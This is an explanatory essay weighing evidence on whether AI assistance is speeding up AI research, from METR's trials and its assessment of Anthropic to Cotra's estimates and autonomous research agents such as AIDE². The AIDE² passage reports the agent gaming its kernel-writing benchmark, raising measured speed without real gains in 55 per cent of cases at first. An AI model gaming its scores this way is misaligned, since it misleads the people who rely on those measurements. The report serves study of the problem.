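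Suppose AI learns to do half of people's remaining tasks each year, and new tasks that only people can do make up 5 per cent of the following year's work. People's share then settles just below 10 per cent, which limits the speed-up to just over ten times. For the share to keep shrinking, new human work has to become rarer as research speeds up, or AI has to learn it ever more quickly. The calculation leaves out the possibility that the new work makes each hour of a person's time worth more, as each wave of programming tools did for programmers. In that case, output can grow even if people's share doesn't shrink.

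Another reason Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence is that many of the limits on AI lie outside the technology. For example, a clinical trial can take 10 to 15 years no matter how good the AI that designed the drug is. Limits like this would slow AI's effects on the world much more than its effects on AI research, where most experiments run on computers. An AI lab could keep speeding up its own research for some time while hospitals changed very little.

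### Lambert's three sources of friction

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, thinks friction in the work itself will stop the loop from accelerating. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay on "lossy" self-improvement, he expects AI to take over most engineering and then much of routine model research, but he names three sources of friction.

One argument that acceleration won't last is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and track many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially when the model must not get worse at anything else. He was a doctoral student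 when researchers were excited about AutoML, software that searches automatically for better model designs, but it never changed his job.

Another limit is that extra agents add less and less. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert adds that copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and he doubts that a laboratory could direct 10,000 agents at one problem.

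The last source of friction is politics. Lambert expects people to keep deciding which projects get computing power when billions of dollars are at stake. He doesn't think this friction is large, but he expects it to remain even as models improve.

These frictions depend on people to different degrees. The shortage of useful tasks comes from the human supervisor's limits and would ease if AI became good at planning research, although Lambert expects models to run into the same problem. The agents' ideas would still be similar in a laboratory without people. That similarity should matter more in choosing a research direction, which nobody can check quickly, than in work such as writing kernels or mathematical proofs, where a program can check every attempt. In that kind of work, thousands of agents can search separately and only one has to succeed.

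Lambert argues that AI research gets more complex as it advances. He borrows the term "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each step towards understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The condition for acceleration already allows for this, because the return to research is lower when ideas get harder to find. Lambert's experience is a reason to expect a low return, but he doesn't measure it. Even if friction slows each round, acceleration is still possible if AI capability grows fast enough to offset it.

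### Limits that would remain without people

A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow a laboratory with no human staff just as it slows one with many. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power. Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates concern how easily labour can replace it, for instance by designing experiments more carefully so that fewer are needed. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If laboratories responded by using much more of it per employee, this would suggest that labour and computing power are good substitutes.

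The simpler version of their model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. At that value, a growing number of AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on a fixed stock of chips, as long as ideas didn't get harder to find too quickly. The other version assumes that useful experiments grow along with the largest models, so it counts the nearly full-sized experiments a laboratory can afford. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers, whether people or AI, would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

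The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is right. There were only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and no direct figures for experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. For the same company and year, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that implies experiments used nine times as much compute as the final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the second version could be badly wrong, because that version in effect assumes that the number of large experiments a laboratory could run never changed.

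A fixed supply of chips could also slow algorithmic progress directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, which together increased training efficiency less than tenfold. They estimate that other improvements would add less than another factor of ten in models that small.

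Most of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that are worth more in larger training runs. The main one is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level that took more computing power. Extrapolating to the computing power typical of notable models in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88 per cent of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

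So part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may be one old idea becoming more valuable as training runs grow. The computing power used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If that growth stopped, laboratories would keep their existing gains at their current scale, but neither human nor AI researchers would get further gains from this source. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so the result for large models depends on a long extrapolation.

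A shortage of good training data might hold back capabilities too. Cunningham and colleagues cite arguments on both sides, including one that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. Toner and colleagues think a shortage is more likely outside AI research. AI companies can record their own researchers at work, but they have much less data on how people run a farm or a factory. A company could therefore automate its own research but still have to collect data for years before the resulting AI was equally useful elsewhere.

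Acceleration can also fade at the end of one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only the second. Doubling the second process's efficiency makes training as a whole 1.33 times as efficient, and quadrupling it makes training 1.6 times as efficient. Improving that process alone can never make training twice as efficient.

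Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing new kinds of models. A laboratory's research could accelerate for a year or two while AI worked through the easy components. The acceleration would then end unless AI had also begun to improve the harder ones. Replacing the remaining staff with the same AI would not prolong it.

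## How much does AI assistance speed up AI research today?

METR estimates that Anthropic's models probably improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. It spent 11 weeks working at the company but could publish little of its evidence. Estimates for individual people range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, partly because they measure different things. Someone who finishes a task in half the time has doubled their speed on it. Labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies what researchers get done, also depends on how much of their work AI helps with and whether the extra work was worth doing. Overall progress speeds up less than labour does because it also needs computing power.

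### Trials on single tasks

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on software they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

Random assignment makes this good evidence about those developers and the AI of early 2025, roughly the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but poor evidence about a laboratory today. The models have since improved a great deal, and people have learned to use them. The developers' mistake about their own speed matters more now, because much of the later evidence is people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

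METR (2026) repeated the experiment with AI from late 2025, using 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, or about 1.2 times as many tasks per hour. Newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less time. Neither result rules out a slowdown, since the intervals run from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more for the returning developers, and from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more for the new ones.

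The true gains were probably larger. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. AI probably helps a lot with such tasks. It was also hard to time people who did something else while several agents worked for them. METR concluded that AI had probably started to speed developers up by late 2025, but that the trial couldn't measure by how much, and it began to redesign the study. The refusals are only weak evidence that AI was useful, because the developers in the first trial also liked a tool that was slowing them down.

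### What people report

Surveys can cover work that nobody would agree to do without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, how AI had changed their work. It asked about speed and value separately. For example, a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week gains a lot of speed, but little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

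The median respondent to METR's survey reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of their work in three ways, such as how many copies of the respondent working without AI the team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI. Value is a closer measure of labour uplift than speed. On one of the questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

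Even the estimates of value may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who benefit a lot from AI may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. However, the median respondent would have given up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This is consistent with a sizeable benefit, although METR considers this evidence weak.

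Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains, and their estimates have risen quickly. The forum user wunan quotes a median gain of twofold and a mean above threefold among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, from a survey with fewer than 20 respondents. The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used is the median answer from a March 2026 poll, in which Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. They compared their output with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic published the result in the model's system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks, but now expects that the true gain was "somewhat lower".

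The question's wording should exclude work like the unnecessary dashboard, but METR suspects that staff still answer with their current, AI-assisted tasks in mind. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to the company's reliance on an earlier staff survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It recommends asking managers about their teams instead.

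A real fourfold labour uplift would be a very large change. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, imagines offering Anthropic a trade. The company would give up all AI assistance, and in return each of its technical staff would get four hours of work done in every hour, including thinking, writing and meetings. If AI already gave a fourfold uplift, Anthropic should be indifferent to the trade. Redwood thought it very unlikely that the uplift was that large. *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI sped up research engineering by about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later. These outside estimates avoid the bias of people rating their own work, but rely on much less knowledge of what happens inside the company.

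### Counting code

Code records, which don't depend on anyone's memory, show that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. A typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

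The 80 per cent measures who wrote the code, and it could have risen just as far without any increase in the total. The eightfold increase measures output, but some of that output is work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would hardly have had an engineer spend four years on this, so the fixes were probably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's ordinary work.

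Google's figures show that people can still be heavily involved when AI writes most of the code. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn. He also said that engineers had to approve this code. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of recursive self-improvement, only 11.9 per cent of Google's proposed code changes involved very little human interaction. If all changes were the same size, at least 63 per cent of the code would be written by AI and also worked on by people. These figures cover all of Google, so its AI researchers may work differently.

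The share of OpenAI's research compute that goes to internal coding by AI has risen 100-fold. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less, and it could have ended at 5 per cent or at 50. The increase is strong evidence that OpenAI now relies much more on AI for coding. But it measures the use of compute, so it isn't strong evidence that OpenAI's research has sped up nearly as much.

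More code also doesn't guarantee more finished software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work records from 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing companies that had just adopted the tools with those that had not yet done so. Coding became more productive, but only part of the gain reached the companies' software output. With agents, the bottleneck was review, because colleagues took longer to check each change, left more comments and sent more of the changes back. Few of these companies do AI research, but AI laboratories have to check code too, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude.

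### From code to labour uplift

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers spent about half their time coding before AI, and that AI has not sped up anything else they do. In the simplest model, research output depends equally on the amount of code and the amount of other work, and labour uplift is

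8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The answer depends surprisingly little on how easily code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers who can code faster should shift time to other work, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made them extremely fast at coding. If it is a good substitute, they should spend most of their time coding, so a smaller gain in coding speed would explain the eightfold increase.

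| Elasticity of substitution | Code per hour of coding, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17 per cent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50 per cent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83 per cent | 2.91 |

An elasticity of zero, as in Amdahl's law, would make the eightfold increase impossible. In that case, a researcher who used to spend half the time coding could at most double both kinds of output, even if coding took no time. So either Anthropic's researchers can make good use of extra code without a matching amount of other work, or much of the extra code has little value.

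Kwa estimates that the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by the middle estimate, 1.83, leaves 4.4 times as much code and an uplift of about 2. Staff may also write code that contributes nothing to research, because they enjoy working with AI. Longer code probably doesn't explain most of the increase, because AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times the old level in the next two quarters.

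His central estimate of the uplift from coding agents alone is about 2.5. This is lower than the fourfold figure that staff reported, but AI also helps with work other than coding. If that work had become 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. However, his assumption about how researchers divided their time is little more than a guess. If coding took up only 30 per cent of their time, eight times as much code would give an uplift of 1.9.

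To get from labour to overall progress, Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which the speed of research is roughly

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If computing power stays the same, a labour uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes an uplift of 3.5. This may be why the Mythos Preview system card reported a fourfold gain for individuals but described the effect on Anthropic's overall progress as "well short of" a doubling. The card also described the gain as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

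### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By the autumn, METR had direct evidence on Anthropic's overall progress. METR staff studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews, and examined figures on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

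Their main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The data included models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR dated such a model from the day most employees could use it. This can change the result a lot. Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above Anthropic's earlier trend at its spring release, while Mythos Preview was almost six points above it, or about five months ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a reader with only the public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed, but he thinks the later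 internal models rule that out.

The result also depends on the method, as other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look too fast, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic catching up with competitors might have a similar effect. METR settled on "around twice" but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

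Higher benchmark scores don't necessarily mean better research either. The index mostly covers well-specified tasks, and the best models score close to full marks on many of its tests. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests. If models have improved more on tasks that programs can score than on other tasks, the index overstates their overall improvement.

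### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If that figure is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. New training methods are one candidate. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Companies had started releasing these models by early 2025, so METR's earlier period already includes some of their effect. They therefore explain the speed-up before October 2025 better than the further speed-up afterwards. A new training method that Anthropic did not disclose could still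 have contributed to the later speed-up.

Readers can't check METR's attribution, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it wanted to withhold information that could help other companies build AI faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Publishing all of it might therefore not have settled the matter.

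There are still some reasons to trust the estimate. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its work, although companies give it free use of their models. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague review that person's work. Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below 2, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

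The agreement is weaker evidence because the two organisations did not use separate data. METR worked from Anthropic's records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Still, METR had little reason to want this answer. Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected much acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Cotra's estimate of tenfold labour uplift

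If overall progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra estimates that AI multiplies researchers' labour by about ten. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The first step separates progress due to better algorithms from progress due to larger training runs. AI's help goes into the algorithms, so if training compute grows no faster than before, the algorithms have to provide all of the extra progress. Suppose algorithms and training compute each used to provide one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units while training compute still provides one, the algorithms must provide three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If training compute used to provide a third of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.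 Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in discovering better algorithms, so research speed rises with the square root of labour. Under this assumption, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which happens about twice as fast in a laboratory working at double speed. The usual growth in staff and chips no longer offsets this, so AI's help has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate for today, after several months of faster progress, to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

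Squaring makes the answer very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table starts from four of METR's figures, attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, and assumes that algorithms and training compute each used to account for half of progress. It leaves out Cotra's last step.

| Pace compared with the earlier period | Pace with AI's contribution alone | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift |
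|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.08 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 2.5 | 4.0 | 16 |

The uplift could therefore be tenfold, but it could also be about threefold, which would be close to what Kwa inferred from the code Anthropic's engineers merged in the spring. The two estimates differ partly because Kwa applies Greenblatt's rule directly to overall progress, while Cotra first sets aside the part that comes from bigger training runs.

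Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI helps only by adding to researchers' labour. AI can also get more useful experiments out of each chip, for example by speeding up kernels or restarting failed runs. If it got 1.5 times as many, the labour uplift required in the third row would fall from six to four. Giving experiments 60 per cent of the weight in the calculation, instead of half, would raise the required uplift from six to about nine.

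The amount of code is another check on the estimate. In Kwa's simplest model, a tenfold uplift requires the increase in code multiplied by the increase in other work to equal 100. With eight times as much code, researchers would have to do more than twelve times as much of everything else, including designing experiments and interpreting results. Code output has probably grown since the spring, but even at 20 times the old level, other work would have to be five times as productive. That seems like a lot for abilities that Anthropic said in April contributed less to the acceleration than engineering. The staff's estimate of twelve doesn't remove the doubt, because it has the same weaknesses as the earlier estimates of two and four.

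The labour uplift is still most likely well above two. If it were only 1.5, under Cotra's assumptions algorithms would improve 1.2 times as fast and overall progress would speed up by about 11 per cent. In that case, either METR's estimate would have to be badly wrong or AI would have to be helping mainly in ways other than saving labour.

### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra expects better AI to speed researchers up further, which would produce better AI sooner. What she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A simplified calculation shows how the time could be so short. It assumes that each two years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, doubles the speed of research. Anthropic has just made about that much progress in 12 months. The next two years' worth would take six months, the two years' worth after that would take three months, and the next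 would take six weeks. Any number of these rounds would take less than 12 months in total.

This requires the pace to keep rising, which is a stronger claim than METR's main result. METR compared two periods, and a single step up in October 2025 followed by steady progress could produce a ratio of 1.9. Mowshowitz mentions that Anthropic's system cards had recently given estimates of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7, before METR got 1.9 with newer internal models. This increase is some evidence that the pace has kept rising rather than stepped up once, but the differences are well within METR's margin of error and the estimates cover only a few months.

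A large uplift doesn't show that the process compounds, either. Cotra argues that the help from AI has to grow just to keep the pace from falling back. Anthropic's index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, so at 1.9 times that pace it would rise by about 26. Even if those 26 points had produced the whole tenfold uplift, each would have added about 9 per cent, short of the 15 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues' calibration requires for self-sustaining acceleration. If labour is only half of research effort, each point added about 4.5 per cent. The latest points may have added more than the average, but a tenfold uplift is compatible with a loop that is too weak to sustain itself.

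There is also little public evidence that the process is about to slow down. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR could rule out bottlenecks such as a shortage of experiment compute. Even without a bottleneck, Ord's point about generation times applies, because the six-week round in the simplified calculation would already be shorter than many large training runs.

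### People still directed the work

The speed-up, whatever its exact size, happened while people ran the research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI working fully autonomously could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. If METR's main estimate is right, AI assistance nearly doubled the pace of progress at a leading laboratory, which would be evidence that AI can make more than a small difference before it works alone.

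This evidence doesn't show whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, because Anthropic kept adding people and chips during the year. METR found only that training compute did not grow faster than before.

Cotra's estimate would also mean that people now do only a small part of the work. By Amdahl's law, with a tenfold uplift, the work people still do can take at most a tenth of the time the whole project used to take. That tenth could include choosing what to test and deciding whether to believe a result, so a laboratory could depend completely on its staff while needing few hours from them per project. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they had seen "signs of life" in AI's attempts to make important contributions without human help, which suggested to them that such contributions could come soon.

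## How much AI research can AI do without people?

AI can now run experiments for days without help if people give it a problem and an automatic way to score its attempts. It does better than expert researchers on some of these problems. It does much worse when it has to work out for itself what counts as a good answer, and people at laboratories still choose what to study.

### Research with a fixed score

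In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, one of the simplest examples of such a loop. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs a short training session and checks whether a fixed measure, such as the model's error in predicting text, has improved. It keeps the edit if so, discards it if not, and starts again. Because a program scores every trial, the agent can run many of them unattended overnight. Karpathy supplied the code, the measure and the procedure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) groups autoresearch with AlphaEvolve because both depend on a program that can check every attempt. The loop doesn't test whether a change that helps a small model also helps a large one.

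AI has improved very quickly at this kind of work. In Anthropic's regular test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

Anthropic's project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one gave AI agents more freedom, because they designed every experiment themselves. It still had a clear score, which ran from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of that gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent using about $18,000 of computing. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so their nearly perfect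 score did not mean that they had solved the problem people cared about.

### AIDE²

Weco AI, which makes research agents, has tried to automate improving them. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe AIDE², a system in which one agent rewrites another. It changes only the other agent's harness, the code around a language model that controls what the model reads, which idea it tries next and how it checks its work.

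After each rewrite, AIDE² ran the new version on a set of tasks, such as training a model to hit a target or finding good solutions to scheduling-style puzzles. Every version had the same budget in dollars, so none could do better just by spending more. A program then graded the new version's solutions on data that the agent had never seen. If the average grade beat the best so far, the new version became the one to rewrite next.

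The system ran for eight days without people. It proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, which took people two years to build, scored 0.749. Two more complete runs also produced improvements, though one kept only two rewrites and the other only four.

The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and put its whole history into every prompt. The final version works on several approaches at once and reads a short summary of its history, which made a typical prompt about 50 times shorter on two of the tests. It matched or beat the commercial agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. It also cheated less on a separate set of kernel-writing tasks, where the share of cases in which the agent raised its measured speed without a matching gain in real training fell from 55 to 32 per cent.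 But one new rule, meant to make the agent ignore lucky high scores, never changed which solution it chose.

People supplied the tasks, the hidden grading, the budgets, the starting agent and the rule for accepting a rewrite. They also chose the two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 for the agent that proposed the rewrites and Gemini 3 Flash for the agent being rewritten. Neither model changed during the run. AIDE² therefore improved how an agent used an existing model, which is useful, but it did not produce a better model.

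### Does a better agent make better improvements?

Weco's commercial agent proposed all 99 rewrites. Each successful rewrite changed the agent that the next round would edit, but Weco's agent stayed the same. Yudkowsky's self-optimising compiler had the same limitation. For the gains to compound, the improved agent has to take over making the improvements and do it better than its predecessor.

Skill at the tasks might not carry over to rewriting another agent. An agent working on a task can try many solutions with little time or compute, but one rewriting another agent has to wait for a full set of test tasks to run after every idea. The resulting grade is also noisy, because the same agent can do well on one run and badly on the next. Practice with quick trials may have taught the agent little about choosing which ideas are worth a long test.

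Srikanth and colleagues tested this directly in what they call an ignition test. They put the best agent discovered in the first 50 rounds in charge of the rewriting for three runs of 50 rounds each, then compared it with three such runs by the commercial agent from the same starting point. The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with the commercial one. The discovered agent got close to its final grade after about 20 rounds, while the commercial agent took about 40, but three runs each are too few to tell whether that was luck. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that a decisive test would cost too much.

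So AIDE² produced a better agent, and that agent could run the loop without obviously doing worse than the one people had built. Whether it was better at improving agents remains unknown, and even a clear win would have established only one step. For acceleration to sustain itself, each generation would have to be better at improving agents than the last, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next gain. A separate survey also called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that some systems have, in limited settings, improved how they produce later updates, but that no study has established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

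### Tests of research judgement

Running experiments well depends partly on choosing them well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this part of research judgement separately from programming. Its eight tasks include selecting training data, training language models and modelling human preferences. The model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports back. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time.

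Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the standard. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model counts as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model's run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months.

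The final scores have improved less dramatically, doubling relative to the experts' about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have mostly become faster at reaching a good result, and have improved less at going beyond it.

None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Of the experts' submissions, 72 per cent combined known methods, 20 per cent tuned an existing one and 8 per cent modified a component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something that beats a good combination of old ideas. TasteVal therefore gives no evidence that models can come up with new ideas when progress depends on them, and little evidence that people would do better under the same limits.

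The experts' one clear remaining advantage was in telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check that the result held.

Anthropic tested research judgement using records of its staff working with Claude. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a direction that turned out to be a detour, showed a model only what had happened up to that point, and asked it for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's suggestion was better. Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

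Claude could score 64 per cent without having better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, and the company says that the comparison is not like for like. If two equally good researchers each took a wrong turn one time in ten, independently of each other, one would choose well at nine in ten of the moments when the other went wrong. In practice, both would probably get some of the same hard decisions wrong, so an equally good colleague would win less than nine times in ten, but nobody has measured how often. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative because both models faced the same moments. Even so, with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, and the judge was another Claude.

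### Questions without a score

The experiment that Salvaggio cited against closed loops removed the score. Kirgis and colleagues, who call their method a shadow evaluation, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble what it was built for. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the results.

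The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers also wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets. During the runs, people repaired a fault in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. The agents did everything else, including searching the literature, repairing broken machines and running hundreds of experiments.

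The authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. They found the literature reviews impressive and the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own. But the agents then tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them after poor results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both spent less than half of their money.

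The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the authors later criticised. One reviewer rejected every draft it saw over about fifteen rounds. The writing agents responded by adding caveats until the claims were defensible, but never revisited the study's design. An AI that can recognise bad research could help to train one that does good research, but these rejections are weak evidence of that ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally perceptive.

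The sample was only two papers. The graders were co-authors of the study, knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, both papers fell well short of acceptance, and a run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software failed in much the same way. Twelve of the collaborators made predictions beforehand. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30 per cent, and most expected the agents to get stuck on engineering problems, which didn't happen.

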